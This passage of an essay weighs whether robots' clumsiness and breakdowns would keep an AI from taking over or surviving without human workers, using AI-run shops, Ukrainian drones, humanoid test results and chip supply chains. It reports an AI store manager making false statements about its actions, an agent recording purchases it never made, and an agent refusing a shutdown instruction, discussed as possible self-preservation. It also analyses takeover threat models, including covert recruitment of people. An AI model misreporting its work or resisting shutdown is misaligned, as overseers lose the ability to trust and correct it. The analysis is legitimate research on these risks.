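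A shortage of willing workers doesn't look like the obstacle, since the 303 advertisements drew 50,953 applications at a median price of $25 per worker. Applicants couldn't tell who was hiring, because the site labelled 300 of the 303 posters as human, including every one that had used a software channel. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026), a survey of AI agents, cautions that the measurement needs to be repeated on other platforms and at other times before anyone generalises from it.

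Andon Labs, a company that tests AI agents by putting them in charge of small businesses, provides better evidence of completed work. It started with a vending machine in the San Francisco office of the AI developer Anthropic. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic's office launched an AI-run vending machine*, reports that within a year the company had moved on to a shop and a café. When the café needed a barista, the AI posted the job advertisement, read the applications, interviewed candidates by phone and made the offers. At the shop, Andon Market, an agent called Luna hired two full-time workers to stock the shelves and serve customers, so it doesn't need a robot for those tasks.

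Luna's authority has limits. Andon Labs is the workers' legal employer and guarantees their pay. Stan's *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker* (2026) reports that in August Luna decided to dismiss a worker who had been late for 17 of 23 shifts, and that it had to be reminded of the lateness policy it had written. Pandey's *AI Boss Fires Human Worker For First Time At San Francisco Store* (2026) adds that people at the company reviewed the recommendation and carried it out. An entry in the OECD's incident database, *AI Store Manager Lies, Surveils Workers, and Makes Erroneous Decisions* (2026), lists false statements by Luna about what it had done and a mistaken attempt to hire somebody in Afghanistan.

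Willison (2026) relays that Mona, the AI manager of the café in Stockholm, ordered 120 eggs for a kitchen without a stove. When the staff objected, Mona suggested using the high-speed oven, and they explained that the eggs would probably explode. Fresh tomatoes kept spoiling, so Mona bought 22.5 kilograms of tinned ones for the fresh sandwiches. The baristas put the strangest purchases on a shelf where customers could see them and called it the Hall of Shame.

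Brooks could fairly cite the eggs to argue that hiring people makes up for an AI's lack of hands, but not for its lack of what he called a direct understanding of the world. The café's staff could supply that understanding too, because they knew what the eggs were for and wanted the café to work. An AI that hired people for a purpose it had to hide would lose most of this help. For example, a courier who doesn't know what is in a parcel can't warn the sender that the contents won't work as planned.

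Lichtenberg's article also describes a test in which about 25 of the magazine's journalists tried to break an Andon agent that was buying supplies for a conference. Faced with dozens of requests at once, the agent lost track of orders, recorded purchases it hadn't made, and bought everything in a rush the night before. It also refused when a journalist told it to shut itself down and return control to a human. The agent may just have been doing its job, since the journalists had also sent it a forged letter and asked it for firearms and marijuana, so the refusal isn't clear evidence of self-preservation as an instrumental goal. Still, it visibly made Lukas Petersson, who runs Andon Labs, stop and think. He brought up the idea of a self-preservation instinct himself, and said with a smile that it "might be great news".

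### Machines that are allowed to fail

These agents make mistakes all the time, just as the robots of 2012 did. Whether that protects anyone depends on what a mistake costs. The case against a robot uprising treats a task as a chain in which every step has to work, so that the chance of success is p^n and shrinks as n grows. Some tasks have the opposite structure. If someone makes n independent attempts, each succeeding with probability p, and one success is enough, then all of them fail with probability (1 − p)^n, and the chance of at least one success is

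1 − (1 − p)^n

If each of ten independent attempts has a 30% chance of success, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.7^10, or about 97%. A plan that needs ten steps to all succeed, each with the same 30% chance, would work about once in 170,000 tries.

| Chance per attempt | 1 attempt | 5 attempts | 10 attempts | 20 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10% | 41% | 65% | 88% |
| 30% | 30% | 83% | 97% | 99.9% |
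| 50% | 50% | 97% | 99.9% | practically certain |

Most real jobs combine a series of steps that must all work with the chance to make repeated attempts. A drone has to take off, fly to the target area, find its target and hit it. If each of these four stages works 74% of the time, the whole flight works about 30% of the time, and sending ten drones raises the chance of at least one hit to 97%. Repetition easily makes up for unreliable steps when there are only a few of them, but a long series takes far more attempts. A job of 100 steps at 95% each succeeds about 0.6% of the time, so the attacker would need nearly 600 attempts for the same 97%.

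This calculation depends heavily on the assumption that the drones fail independently. Suppose that the defenders jam every drone on half of all days, and that each drone has a 60% chance of success on the other days. The average drone still succeeds 30% of the time. But ten drones together now have only about a 50% chance of a hit, and sending another hundred wouldn't help, because they all fail on the days when the defenders jam them.

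Failures must also do little to set back the plan, and they mustn't warn anyone. The same formula applies to recruiting people. If one stranger in a hundred would agree to run a suspicious errand, an AI that asked 500 of them would almost certainly find a helper (99.3%). But if one in a hundred would call the police, the AI would be just as likely to be reported. The covert stage of Bostrom's scenario requires a long series of things to stay secret, and a secret plan may not get another chance after one failure, unlike a weapon that can miss nine times and succeed on the tenth.

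### Drones in Ukraine

The war in Ukraine has been a large-scale test of this arithmetic. Ukraine produced roughly two million drones in 2024. Many were first-person-view drones, small aircraft costing a few hundred dollars that a pilot steers into a target using the onboard camera. In February 2025, Jack Watling and Nick Reynolds of the Royal United Services Institute, a British defence think tank, reported that 60 to 80% of Ukraine's first-person-view drones failed to reach their targets. A factory would reject a robot arm that failed that often, yet they also found that small drones accounted for 60 to 70% of the Russian equipment that Ukraine damaged or destroyed. The following month, Roman Kostenko, the secretary of the Ukrainian parliament's defence committee, told the New York Times that drones caused about 70% of casualties on both sides.

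If 20 to 40% of drones arrive, sending ten at one target gives an 89 to 99% chance that at least one gets there, so long as they don't all meet the same jammer. A drone that arrives doesn't always destroy its target, particularly if the target is a tank, but at these prices the army can send another. In his essay, Munroe made an exception for military drones, though he expected them to run out of fuel and missiles quickly. He was thinking of a few large, expensive aircraft. Cheap, disposable drones don't need a long mean time between failures, since each has to work for only about twenty minutes.

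At that time people flew nearly all of the drones. The drones used autonomy mainly in the last few hundred metres of the flight, where jamming often cuts the radio link. The pilot picked a target on the screen, and software kept the drone pointed at it. Kateryna Bondar of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, an American research institute, estimated in March 2025 that autonomous guidance could raise the hit rate from 10–20% to 70–80%. Only a small fraction of Ukraine's drones had it.

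Lanier's argument has held up fairly well in one respect, since cheap flying weapons became one of the main ways of killing people in a war without any involvement from a rogue AI. His claim that the AI behind the drone would be "of little importance" has held up less well. By Bondar's figures, software cuts the number of attempts needed per hit from about seven to between one and two, with the same airframe and explosive. This is a small example of Muehlhauser's point, although he had a different kind of intelligence in mind.

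The war therefore shows that machines can be deadly without being reliable. It is much weaker evidence about AI takeover, because people built these drones, charged the batteries, strapped on the explosives, chose the targets and carried replacements to the front. After three years of fighting, neither army could hold a village with drones alone, and both still sent infantry. An attacker can destroy a power station even if nine attempts in ten fail, but running one requires getting thousands of small things right every day for years. Munroe's robots could never complete that kind of chain, and for now human workers run power stations.

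## Are robots still clumsy and unreliable?

Munroe was joking about the robots of 2012, and the DARPA Robotics Challenge showed those of 2015. Investors have since put very large sums into humanoid robots, whose makers promise that they will be able to take over almost any manual job. In *Why Today's Humanoids Won't Learn Dexterity* (September 2025), Brooks called it "pure fantasy thinking" to expect this within decades. He has a commercial interest, because his current company, Robust AI, makes wheeled warehouse robots, and investors had asked him why he bothered when humanoids would soon take most jobs. But he gave his reasons in enough detail for others to check, and some have already been tested.

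### Teaching a hand by video

In 1961 Heinrich Ernst, a doctoral student at MIT, got a computer-controlled arm and hand to pick up and stack blocks. The parallel-jaw gripper, which has two fingers that move together and apart, followed a few years later and is still the most common robot hand. Brooks used such grippers at Stanford in the 1970s, and Rethink sold very similar ones, with a camera added, in the 2010s. Researchers have built many hands with jointed fingers, but Brooks wrote that nobody had made one strong, robust and long-lasting enough for real industrial work. Like Munroe, he was arguing from hardware that wears out, which was unusual for him.

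Most of the essay is about learning. In end-to-end learning, a neural network is given inputs and the desired outputs, and training works out everything in between. The method had transformed speech recognition, image labelling and language, and companies building humanoid robots hoped it would do the same for robot hands if they recorded people at work. *Project Go-Big* describes how the Californian company Figure taught a robot to find its way around rooms using only video of humans. Tesla's workers wore helmets and backpacks with five cameras while doing jobs such as folding a T-shirt.

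Brooks objected that the earlier successes had not started from raw data. For speech, engineers typically sample the microphone signal about 16,000 times a second, boost the high frequencies that distinguish consonants, cut the signal into overlapping slices of about 25 milliseconds and split each slice into frequency bands. Much of this comes from telephone engineers, who had worked out which parts of a signal a listener needs. For images, the software arranges the pixels in a grid so that neighbouring points in the scene stay neighbours. The first layers of the network then look for the same patterns everywhere, so the network treats a cat in the bottom left corner the same as a cat at the top. Kunihiko Fukushima based that design on studies of the visual cortex in cats and monkeys. Even for a language model, other software first cuts the text into common word pieces, and the model then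 turns each piece into a long list of numbers.

Engineers could prepare sound and pictures so well because people had long been recording, transmitting and replaying them. Nobody has comparable technology for touch.

To show how much touch matters, Brooks pointed to two videos from Roland Johansson's laboratory at Umeå University in Sweden. In the first, a woman takes a match from a box and lights it in seven seconds. In the second, her fingertips are anaesthetised, and she fumbles repeatedly, fails to pick up a match that has fallen on the table, and takes four times as long. The hairless skin of a human hand has about 17,000 sensitive touch receptors, roughly 1,000 of them at the tip of each finger. They come in four types, which differ in how quickly they adapt to pressure and how large an area they cover. Some detect the tiny vibrations of an object that is starting to slip. Sensors in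 the muscles and tendons measure stretch and force.

A video shows where the fingers went, but not how hard they pressed or when the object began to slip. Teleoperation doesn't help much, because the operator feels little or nothing through the controls. Brooks agreed with a list of the robots' limitations drawn up by Benjie Holson, a colleague at Robust AI: no force feedback at the wrist, little finger control beyond opening and closing, no sense of touch, and a precision of perhaps one to three centimetres. Folding towels is a popular demonstration because robots can do it despite all of these weaknesses.

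He also doubted that the robots were learning the right kind of thing. The usual methods teach a robot a policy, which turns current sensor readings into an action, whereas people seem to follow a plan and use touch to adjust it as they go. He concluded that profitable humanoids with even minimal dexterity were more than ten years away.

The match experiment is weaker evidence than it looks. The woman had relied on the feeling in her fingertips all her life and lost it suddenly, yet she still lit the match in about half a minute. One reader of the essay suggested that a machine might learn the same tasks from different signals. Another mentioned a woman who was born without a sense of touch but lives independently and has a job. Brooks replied that her dexterity fell far short of what factories and nursing require, and that workers often have to find things by feel where they cannot see.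 He is probably right about tasks like reaching into a bag, but it would take experiments to find out whether a robot needs touch when it can see what it is doing.

### Robots that work by sight

Holson set up such an experiment the same month. He published 15 household challenges for robots that he thought would require more than cameras and simple grippers, and he expected the hardest to take a year or more. Scientific American's *He built the ultimate test for humanoid robots, and they beat it* reports that within months a robot from Physical Intelligence, a San Francisco company, completed 11 of them, including washing windows and spreading peanut butter. The robot had no force sensors, so its software estimated force from wrist-camera images of the knife bending and the bread squashing. Holson said he had "wildly underestimated" robots that work by sight.

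This undercuts Brooks's argument, since he had relied on Holson's account of what such robots lacked. It does less to support the companies he criticised, because Physical Intelligence's robot learned each task from hundreds of demonstrations in which a person teleoperated it, not from films of people using their own hands. Figure has also moved some way towards Brooks's position. Its *Introducing Helix 02* describes a later system that uses touch sensors in the fingertips as well as cameras in the palms.

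The software behind these results is the vision-language-action model. It starts as a network trained on pictures and text, so it already connects the word "teapot" with what teapots look like. Engineers then train it on recordings of robots at work. Each recording contains camera images, the robot's joint positions, an instruction such as "pick up the peeler", and the movements that followed. The network learns to predict the movements from the other data. When the system is in use, the robot makes the movements the network predicts.

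*π0.7* (Ai, Amin and colleagues, 2026), a paper from Physical Intelligence, describes one of these models. It has about five billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a network, and a smaller part of the network produces the movements. The model receives pictures from up to four cameras, including some from the previous few seconds. It then predicts 50 small movements, about one second of motion on most of the company's robots. The robot carries out the first 15 or 25 while the model prepares the next batch from newer pictures, so it corrects its course two or three times a second.

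Earlier models learned mainly from good demonstrations. π0.7 also learned from clumsy and failed attempts, each labeled with its speed, its quality from 1 to 5, and any mistakes. When the robot performs a task, its prompt specifies quality 5 and no mistakes. Performance kept improving as the labeled data grew, whereas adding poorer recordings without labels could make the model worse. The model can also receive a picture, generated by another network, of how the scene should look a few seconds later.

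This is relevant to symbol grounding, which Brooks treated as unsolved in 2014. A model of this kind links a word to part of an image and to a way of gripping the object. π0.7 usually succeeded when someone asked for the object they would use to eat soup, although no instruction in its training was phrased that way. Its grounding is good enough for it to fetch the spoon, though it may still have little understanding of what soup is for.

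### Familiar and unfamiliar tasks

Ai and colleagues report that π0.7 often succeeded more than 90% of the time on tasks from its training, such as making espresso or folding laundry. On unfamiliar tasks, or familiar tasks with an unfamiliar robot, it succeeded 60 to 80% of the time.

The company's best test of π0.7 was folding shirts with a pair of large industrial arms. The company had collected its folding data on smaller, lighter robots and had no laundry data from the large arms. π0.7 succeeded 80% of the time. Ten of the company's most experienced teleoperators, who averaged 375 hours of practice but had also never folded a shirt with the large arms, succeeded 80.6% of the time. π0.7 even brought the large arms straight down, which suited them better than the operators' usual method with the small robot of tilting the gripper to pin the cloth against the table.

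The software therefore did about as well as an expert using the same equipment for the first time. Almost any adult can fold a shirt by hand, but the experts using the robot arms failed with about one in five. Some of those failures must be due to unfamiliarity with the arms. The rest probably come from using two-fingered grippers without feeling the cloth, as Brooks would expect.

The robot had more trouble with longer jobs. Simply telling it to cook a sweet potato in an air fryer did not work, because the job has many stages and can take five minutes. A person had to talk it through the job with instructions such as "open the air fryer". The researchers then trained another model on those instructions to replace the person giving them, and the robot performed about as well.

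It is hard to tell how new the task was. Ai and colleagues acknowledge that they can't always know whether such a large collection of recordings contains something similar. MIT Technology Review discussed this in *AI breakthroughs in robotics won't change your life any time soon* (8 October 2026). According to a summary in Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026), the robot nearly loaded the sweet potato, and the company later found small amounts of relevant training data that may explain how. The magazine also reported that the most advanced systems, including Google DeepMind's Gemini Robotics, were very likely to fail at anything outside their training data. Based on the figures for π0.7, this seems too pessimistic about small changes but fair for long jobs without coaching.

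Holson also warned, in Scientific American, that the robot that had completed his challenges might fail with a different table, lighting or sock. He said each step towards generality seemed to need about ten times as much data.

### Who is controlling the robot?

These results come from experiments in which researchers counted the failures. Most people see robots in videos, which may leave out failed attempts. *14 Reasons Robotics is Hard* (Newman, 2026) points out that a video's makers may also have removed every difficulty from the scene, and that editing can make the robot look faster and steadier than it is.

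A robot in a video may be teleoperated, repeating a routine that engineers prepared for one room, or deciding for itself what to do. Only the last case provides much evidence about its software, and teleoperation demonstrates only the robot's body. Black (2026) writes in *These Humanoid Robots Will Bring Clarity to All the Hype* that the robots doing backflips and group dances are usually controlled by a human with a remote or by a program that can do nothing else. The 1X Neo, a $20,000 home robot, still needs a remote operator for most tasks, according to Newsroom America.

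A robot that works autonomously may still be unreliable. In January 2026 Figure released a video of a humanoid that unloaded a dishwasher, put the dishes away, reloaded the machine and started it. Ngo (2026), in *US's Figure AI humanoid robot completes longest fully autonomous task*, reports that this took four minutes and 61 separate actions, with no human intervention. A robot that couldn't recover from mistakes would have to succeed at each action about 98.9% of the time to complete all 61 half the time. The video doesn't show whether Figure's robot can do this in any kitchen, which would be extraordinary, or managed it once in a kitchen it had practised in, which would still be a good demonstration.

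### Unfamiliar homes

Homes are the hardest test because no engineer has prepared them for robots. Physical Intelligence's *π0.5* (2025) calls generalisation the biggest challenge in robotics, ahead of agility and dexterity. Generalisation here means the ability to do even a simple task in a new place or with new objects.

Brooks has kept score here since 2018, when he published dated forecasts for several technologies. In July 2026 Brooks, in *House Cleaning My January 1, 2018 Predictions*, reviewed three of them that concern robots around the home:

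- **Finding the way around.** He had expected a laboratory demonstration of a robot that could navigate just about any American home, with its steps and clutter, in 2026 at the earliest. He wrote that nobody had shown one yet. The "homes" in company videos were film sets with wide, clear walkways and no people, and he could compare them with real ones because iRobot had put 55 million cleaning robots into homes.
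- **Care of the elderly.** He had forecast that no robot would help old people with several physical tasks, such as getting out of bed, washing and using the toilet, before 2028. He knew of no robot that could do even one of them again and again.
- **Delivery to the door.** He had also ruled out, before 2028, a robot that carries a parcel from the van into the house. Food delivery robots still need one person to load them, another to unload them and a remote operator for emergencies.

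It is easier to correctly forecast that something will not happen before a certain year than to forecast when it will happen, and Brooks marked two of his "not before" forecasts correct eighteen months early. He also judges other people's demonstrations strictly. Still, his standard is close to what a customer would want, and he admitted he had been too optimistic about research on care for the elderly.

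Two months later, Figure published results from trials of its humanoids in homes. *Physical AI takes robots into factory pilots and home trials* (Salvador, 2026) reports that the robots tidied living rooms, folded towels and made beds in 30 homes they had never been in. They finished the whole job in 56% of trials, compared with 9% for a version of the model that had not learned from Figure's collection of human behaviour. That gap is the strongest sign so far that recordings of people can teach a robot something useful, which Brooks had doubted. Figure ran the trials itself, but a company inventing a success rate for an advertisement would have chosen a higher one.

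Tests in simulation show a similar drop from short tasks to whole jobs. eWeek's *Humanoid Robot Hype Meets an 88% Household Task Fail Rate* cites a Stanford University report in which the best method succeeded in 89.4% of attempts on RLBench, a set of mostly short, tidy tasks. On BEHAVIOR-1K, which covers 1,000 realistic household activities, the best team fully completed 12.4% of tasks.

| Test | Where it took place | Success rate |
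|---|---|---|
| π0.7, tasks from its training | Real robots | Often above 90% |
| π0.7, unfamiliar tasks or robots | Real robots | 60–80% |
| Figure's humanoids, household jobs | 30 unfamiliar homes | 56% |
| RLBench, short tasks | Simulation | 89.4% |
| BEHAVIOR-1K, whole household activities | Simulation | 12.4% |

The tests differ too much to support a ranking of the companies. But BEHAVIOR-1K runs in simulation, where motors don't burn out and cables don't work loose, so the hardware breakdowns Munroe describes can't explain the failures there. The software lost track of a long job or mishandled an object, which is much closer to Brooks's complaint.

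A robot with a 56% chance of success on each job would finish five in a row about once in eighteen attempts. A family might tolerate a robot that makes beds badly, but not one that drops someone while helping them get up. Even in the 2036 care home that Rachman, Lemon and Brady (2026) imagine in *What “Safe Robot” Means*, humanoids carry laundry and coffee while human staff look after the residents. Estimates of when useful home robots will arrive vary. Jonathan Hurst of Agility Robotics, which makes humanoids, expects them in ten years, while Holson now expects them to take at least six years, down from at least fifteen.

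### Walking and falling

Humanoid robots' legs have improved faster than their hands. In the first half-marathon for humanoids, held in Beijing in April 2025, the winning robot took about 2 hours and 40 minutes and needed three battery changes, and most of the 21 entrants did not finish. By June 2026, TechCentral.ie's *Robots can pour cocktails and run marathons* treated running as an ordinary ability for humanoids and focused on the jobs they can't do.

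Deepak Pathak, who runs the robotics company Skild AI, explained in Fortune (2025) why running is easier for a robot than climbing stairs or picking up a bottle. A robot running along a pavement touches only the ground, but for the other tasks it has to keep looking and correcting itself. This is another example of Moravec's paradox, this time within robotics, since the feats that impress an audience are easier than routine chores.

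A robot that rarely falls can still be dangerous when it does. People walk on springy legs and store energy in their tendons from one step to the next, but Brooks explained that most humanoids have stiff legs and balance using powerful motors. When the robot stumbles, it uses those motors to throw a leg out quickly and catch itself. The legs pass the extra energy into the ground within a fraction of a second if the robot recovers, but if it falls, a fast-moving metal leg hits whatever is nearby.

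The danger grows steeply with size. Suppose an engineer enlarges a robot by a factor s in every direction. Its volume grows as s³, and so does its mass m if the materials stay the same. Brooks stopped there, and calculated that a robot twice the size involves 2³ = 8 times as much energy. But a taller robot also falls further. The energy that a fall releases is

E = m × g × h

where g is the strength of gravity and h is the distance that the robot's centre of mass drops. Since m grows as s³ and h grows as s, the energy grows as s⁴, and doubling the size multiplies it by 16. For example, if a 10-kilogram robot's centre of mass drops 40 centimetres, the fall releases about 39 joules, as much as a 4-kilogram bag dropped from a height of one metre. A version twice as tall weighs 80 kilograms, its centre of mass drops 80 centimetres, and the fall releases about 628 joules, as much as 64 kilograms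 dropped from a metre. The larger robot may be worse still, because the strength of a leg depends on its cross-section, which grows only as s², so it needs proportionally thicker and heavier legs.

This is why people can mingle with half-size humanoids at trade shows but learn little from it about full-size ones. Brooks advised staying at least three metres from a walking full-size robot, and recalled being much too close to one of Agility's when it fell. A commenter who appeared to work with Agility replied that factories can keep the robots in separate enclosures, and considered 24 months a conservative estimate for a version that could safely leave them. Brooks told the commenter not to expect it that soon.

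He expected most "humanoids" to have wheels within fifteen years, and some already do. 智东西's *联手Physical Intelligence，美国配送机器人创企进军人形机器人* (2026), a Chinese trade report, describes a wheeled model from the delivery company Robot.com. The company had placed nearly 40 of them with about a dozen customers by June. One of these humanoids loads food into delivery robots at a golf course in New York.

The risk to bystanders will slow sales, because regulators are unlikely to approve a machine that might break its owner's leg. But that risk wouldn't deter an AI that doesn't mind hurting people.

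### Long shifts

Robots are most useful when somebody has narrowed the job for them, as was true in 2014. According to Scientific American's *Why Humanoid Robots Still Can't Survive in the Real World*, Agility's Digit carries containers in warehouses, Figure's robots work on assembly lines, and the Walker S2, from the Chinese company UBTECH, lifts loads and can change its own battery.

UBTECH sent more than 1,000 humanoid robots to factories in 2025, according to Briefly's *Humanoid robots step up their game*. But a roboticist at the company said that deployment was still at an early stage. The robots' batteries last only hours, and human operators still directly control them for many activities, while recording data to train later robots. The number of robots delivered is therefore a poor measure of how much work they do on their own.

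Data on robots' operating hours are scarcer. Figure reported in November 2025 that its robots at a BMW plant in South Carolina had run for more than 1,250 hours over eleven months and loaded more than 90,000 metal parts for welding. Its target was to place more than 99% of parts correctly. At 99%, about 900 of those parts would have been misplaced. It also aimed for shifts without human intervention, but did not publish how often people had stepped in. The forearm, which packs motors and wiring into a small space, failed most often. Atkeson's team also had trouble with its robot's forearms ten years earlier.

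These hours are impressive by the standards of 2015, when Atkeson's robot ran for hours or days between failures, but they add up to only about 52 days of continuous work, on one task, with engineers close by. A machine that has to keep a power station running faces 8,760 hours a year and far more varied tasks. CleanTechnica (2025) distinguishes doing a task correctly from continuing to do it without breaking down, and argues that hands as dexterous as a person's are inherently prone to failure. Better software improves accuracy, but it does less to prevent worn tendons and loose cables, except by moving the machine more gently.

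Physical Intelligence's *Frontier Models for Every Robot* (2026) announces a service that lets companies upload recordings from their robots, adapt a model to their own task, and run it on remote computers. This makes it much easier to teach a robot a new job, though someone still has to teach it. A robot that relies on such a service is also useless when it loses its connection, as the machines at Fukushima were.

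Better evidence on breakdowns should come soon, because Agility listed its shares in November 2026 and Black expects the company's quarterly reports to cover safety and mechanical problems as well as sales. Its early disclosures describe faster charging and longer working periods, but also a price still too high for most customers.

### How much of the 2014 picture still holds

Munroe's description of robots falling over on their way out of the laboratory is out of date. Many humanoids can now walk, and some can run for miles.

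Progress in robot grasping weakens Brooks's case but does not overturn it. Robots can now handle cloth, knives and kitchen appliances that they could not handle in 2014, and they can do so without the sense of touch he thought essential. They are still slow and use only two fingers, and no robot has hands better than a person's, which was one of his requirements for a malevolent AI. But he forecast that dexterous robot hands would be generally available no earlier than 2030 and, he hoped, by 2040. Hands could therefore be ready within fifteen years, so only his other requirements, an understanding of the world and of people, could justify expecting malevolent AI to take centuries.

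The view that robots are clumsy and unreliable is most accurate in unfamiliar homes, where a robot that finishes about half its jobs is a research result but not yet ready for household use. It is also accurate for long periods of work without help, although the evidence is thin because companies publish successes more readily than repair logs. Every robot that has worked for months has had people nearby to charge it, free it when it gets stuck and replace its parts.

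## Could an AI do without human workers?

An AI, like a robot, needs people to keep it running. It runs on chips in data centres, and people build and repair the data centres, the power stations that supply them and the factories that make the chips. The roboticists' argument can therefore take another form, which is that an AI that got rid of people would soon stop working. The replies about persuasion and computer networks do not answer this version. AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, used it against Yudkowsky, who had compared losing a conflict with a powerful AI to everyone on Earth falling dead in the same second. The group replied that both sides would lose in that case, and that the killing would be a form of suicide for the AI.

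The argument needs both Munroe's point that machines keep breaking and Brooks's point that repairing them takes dexterity and knowledge of the world that no machine has yet matched.

### What people do for an AI

In January 2026, Ajeya Cotra, who works at the AI evaluation organisation METR, defined a set of AI systems as self-sufficient if they could keep making copies of themselves indefinitely after every human had suddenly died. To stay switched on, they would have to operate robots that maintain the power supply and the buildings around the chips. To grow, they would also have to mine very pure quartz, turn it into silicon wafers, etch the wafers into chips, and build new data centres and power stations. She wrote that AI systems clearly could not do this yet.

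The graphics processors that run AI wear out after about five to seven years, according to AI Impacts. At an average of six years, a data centre with 100,000 of them would need about 46 replacements a day. Some parts fail sooner. Meta reported in 2024 that unexpected faults, most of them in the hardware, had interrupted the training of its Llama 3 model 419 times in 54 days on about 16,000 chips, or about once every three hours. Software restarted the job nearly every time with little help from engineers, but it couldn't repair broken chips.

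Replacements come from one of the most complicated supply chains in the world. Only a few companies, in different countries, can perform each step, and much of what they know exists only in their engineers' heads. Timothy B. Lee, a journalist who covers AI and robotics, discussed this with Cotra in *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, a debate for the magazine Asterisk. He imagined that everyone in the semiconductor industry disappeared but left behind all the machines and textbooks. Lee thought the rest of humanity might need decades to restart the factories, because thousands of people in Taiwan each know something like the right settings for one particular machine. Cotra guessed that today's AI systems need tens of millions of people to sustain them. Nobody seems to have counted, and she wanted someone to map the whole chain and track the number over time.

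She gave two answers to the thought experiment. The first was that companies will train AI on these unwritten skills because automating them is profitable. The second was that a sufficiently capable AI could read the textbooks, do the job badly at first and improve by trial and error. Trial and error works better for finding the right machine setting than for learning to avoid a mistake that wrecks the only machine of its kind.

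How soon an AI would stop without human workers depends on how much power and hardware it needs. A gas-fired power station shuts down when the gas stops flowing, but existing chips could last for years if something supplied them with electricity. If one chip and one solar panel were enough to run an AI as capable as a good engineer, a pair of robots could collect more chips and panels from empty buildings long before anyone had to make new ones. The argument is therefore weaker against a small, efficient AI than against one that fills a data centre. But the robots would still have to find the parts, connect them and repair each other, and robots are worst at this kind of unplanned work.

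### The people behind driverless taxis

Driverless taxis show how much human work automation can hide. When Brooks reviewed his old forecasts in July 2026, he listed three groups of people who support the cars of Waymo, the largest American operator. Passengers can call customer agents when something goes wrong. Other remote workers can give a car commands, such as to ignore a traffic light that has lost power, or to give up on a right turn and turn left instead. Gig workers who sign up through an app called Honk go to the cars to fix small physical problems, such as a door that a passenger left open.

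Brooks was defending his forecast, because Waymo appears to have delivered driverless taxis earlier than he expected. He argued that these are not the cars people had promised, which would drive entirely by themselves. He contrasted them with his own company's warehouse robots, which work without remote operators. But those robots have human helpers too, since anyone in the warehouse can grab one and push it somewhere else.

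He did not say how many helpers there are for each car, which is what matters commercially. If one person can look after fifty taxis, the company has saved nearly all the labour of driving. The ratio would matter much less to an AI that had removed people, because a taxi that drives perfectly is still useless if it is standing in the road with its door open and there is nobody to spend two seconds closing it.

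A small motor could close the door. Engineers often work around a robot's lack of dexterity by changing the object instead of the robot, and Lee thought cheap, reliable robots with poor hands could do most jobs if people gave the world's machines bigger knobs. But somebody has to notice each of these small tasks and redesign something to remove it, and there are many of them, including climbing telephone poles and crawling under floors to connect cables. Lee pointed out that they are also spread around the world, so a mine in Chile needs a person in Chile even if robots do 99% of the work there.

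### When robots could sustain themselves

A simple condition describes what a workforce of robots would need in order to last. Over its life, a robot must do more useful work than it takes to build the robot, keep it in repair and run its share of the industry that supports it. If an hour of work means what a competent person does in an hour, the condition is

q × R > B + (R / F) × c + S

where R is the number of hours the robot runs before it is scrap, and q is how much it gets done per hour compared with a person. B is the work needed to build it, including its parts and materials. F is the mean time between failures, so R / F is the number of breakdowns, and c is the work needed to repair each one. S is the robot's share of the work of running mines, power stations, chip factories and data centres.

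These invented figures illustrate the condition. Suppose a robot lasts three years and takes 3,000 hours of work to build, its share of industry comes to 6,000 hours, and each breakdown stops it for a day and takes ten hours of work to fix.

| Robot | Hours it runs | Useful work | Repairs | Building and industry | Left over |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fails every 500 hours, half human speed | 25,100 | 12,500 | 500 | 9,000 | 3,000 |
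| Fails every 50 hours, half human speed | 17,800 | 8,900 | 3,600 | 9,000 | −3,700 |
| Fails every 500 hours, 30% of human speed | 25,100 | 7,500 | 500 | 9,000 | −2,000 |
| Fails every 50 hours, full human speed | 17,800 | 17,800 | 3,600 | 9,000 | 5,200 |

The first robot does enough work to replace itself and build one more. The second breaks down ten times as often, so it spends more time out of action and needs more repairs, and a workforce of such robots would shrink to nothing. The third hardly ever breaks down but is so clumsy that it does too little work to replace itself. The last one fails as often as the second but works as fast as a person, so it does more than enough work to maintain and replace itself. Munroe's complaint and Brooks's are therefore partly interchangeable, because skill and sturdiness can each make up for some lack of the other.

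For comparison, Figure's robots at the BMW plant ran for about 1,250 hours in eleven months, with people looking after them.

The condition adds up hours as if any robot could do any job, so it misses another way poor dexterity can make a robot workforce fail. If no robot can replace a particular valve in a power station, the station will eventually stop, even if there is a surplus of 5,000 hours elsewhere. A self-sustaining workforce needs enough total hours and, for each essential task, at least one machine that can do it.

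### How fast could robots multiply?

The hardest quantity to estimate is S, because every industry buys from many others. In *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (2026), Damon Binder, a researcher at the grant-making organisation Coefficient Giving, estimated it from the American government's input-output tables, which record what each of 402 industries buys from the rest. Binder assumed that AGI exists and can operate robots well enough to replace all human labour in production. Nearly everything the economy makes can then go into making more machines, including more robot workers. With 2017 production methods and no new technology, Binder found that physical output could double about once a year, or in well under two years allowing for construction time.

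Today's economy grows much more slowly because it consumes about four fifths of what it produces, and a new factory is useless without people to staff it. Binder also calculated that a $30,000 robot that replaced a $30-an-hour worker around the clock would pay for itself in six weeks, or 1,000 hours of work. This assumes the robot never stops and works as fast as a person. Not counting repairs, a robot that ran two thirds of the time at a third of human speed would pay for itself in about 27 weeks, which would still be an excellent investment.

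Binder's result is a serious answer to the argument from breakdowns. Robots and chips make up such a small part of the automated economy that even a tenfold increase in their cost would barely slow its growth. A robot that wears out ten times as fast costs roughly ten times as much per hour, so the economy could still grow quickly with very fragile robots, as long as other robots could replace them. The answer to Brooks is much weaker, because Binder mostly assumes the ability that Brooks doubts. Binder argues that an AI able to do every remote job could also control a machine, that remotely operated manipulators have done skilled work since the 1940s, and that people farm and weld using artificial hands with two hooked fingers. These are good reasons to think that simple grippers can do a lot under intelligent control, although the people using hooks also had the rest of a human body.

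Binder argues that if robots could do all but one task in twenty, workers released from the automated tasks could do the remaining one, and production could grow twentyfold before labour ran short. This is right for an economy with people in it, but an AI that had killed them would have no one to do that task and would not survive. Robots could therefore make very fast growth possible without making an AI independent of people.

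In 2025, Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar of Forethought, a research organisation in Oxford, described an industrial explosion that would happen in stages. They thought that human workers directed by AI might raise physical output tenfold within a few years, and that fully automated factories could then copy themselves about once a year, even before nanotechnology was developed.

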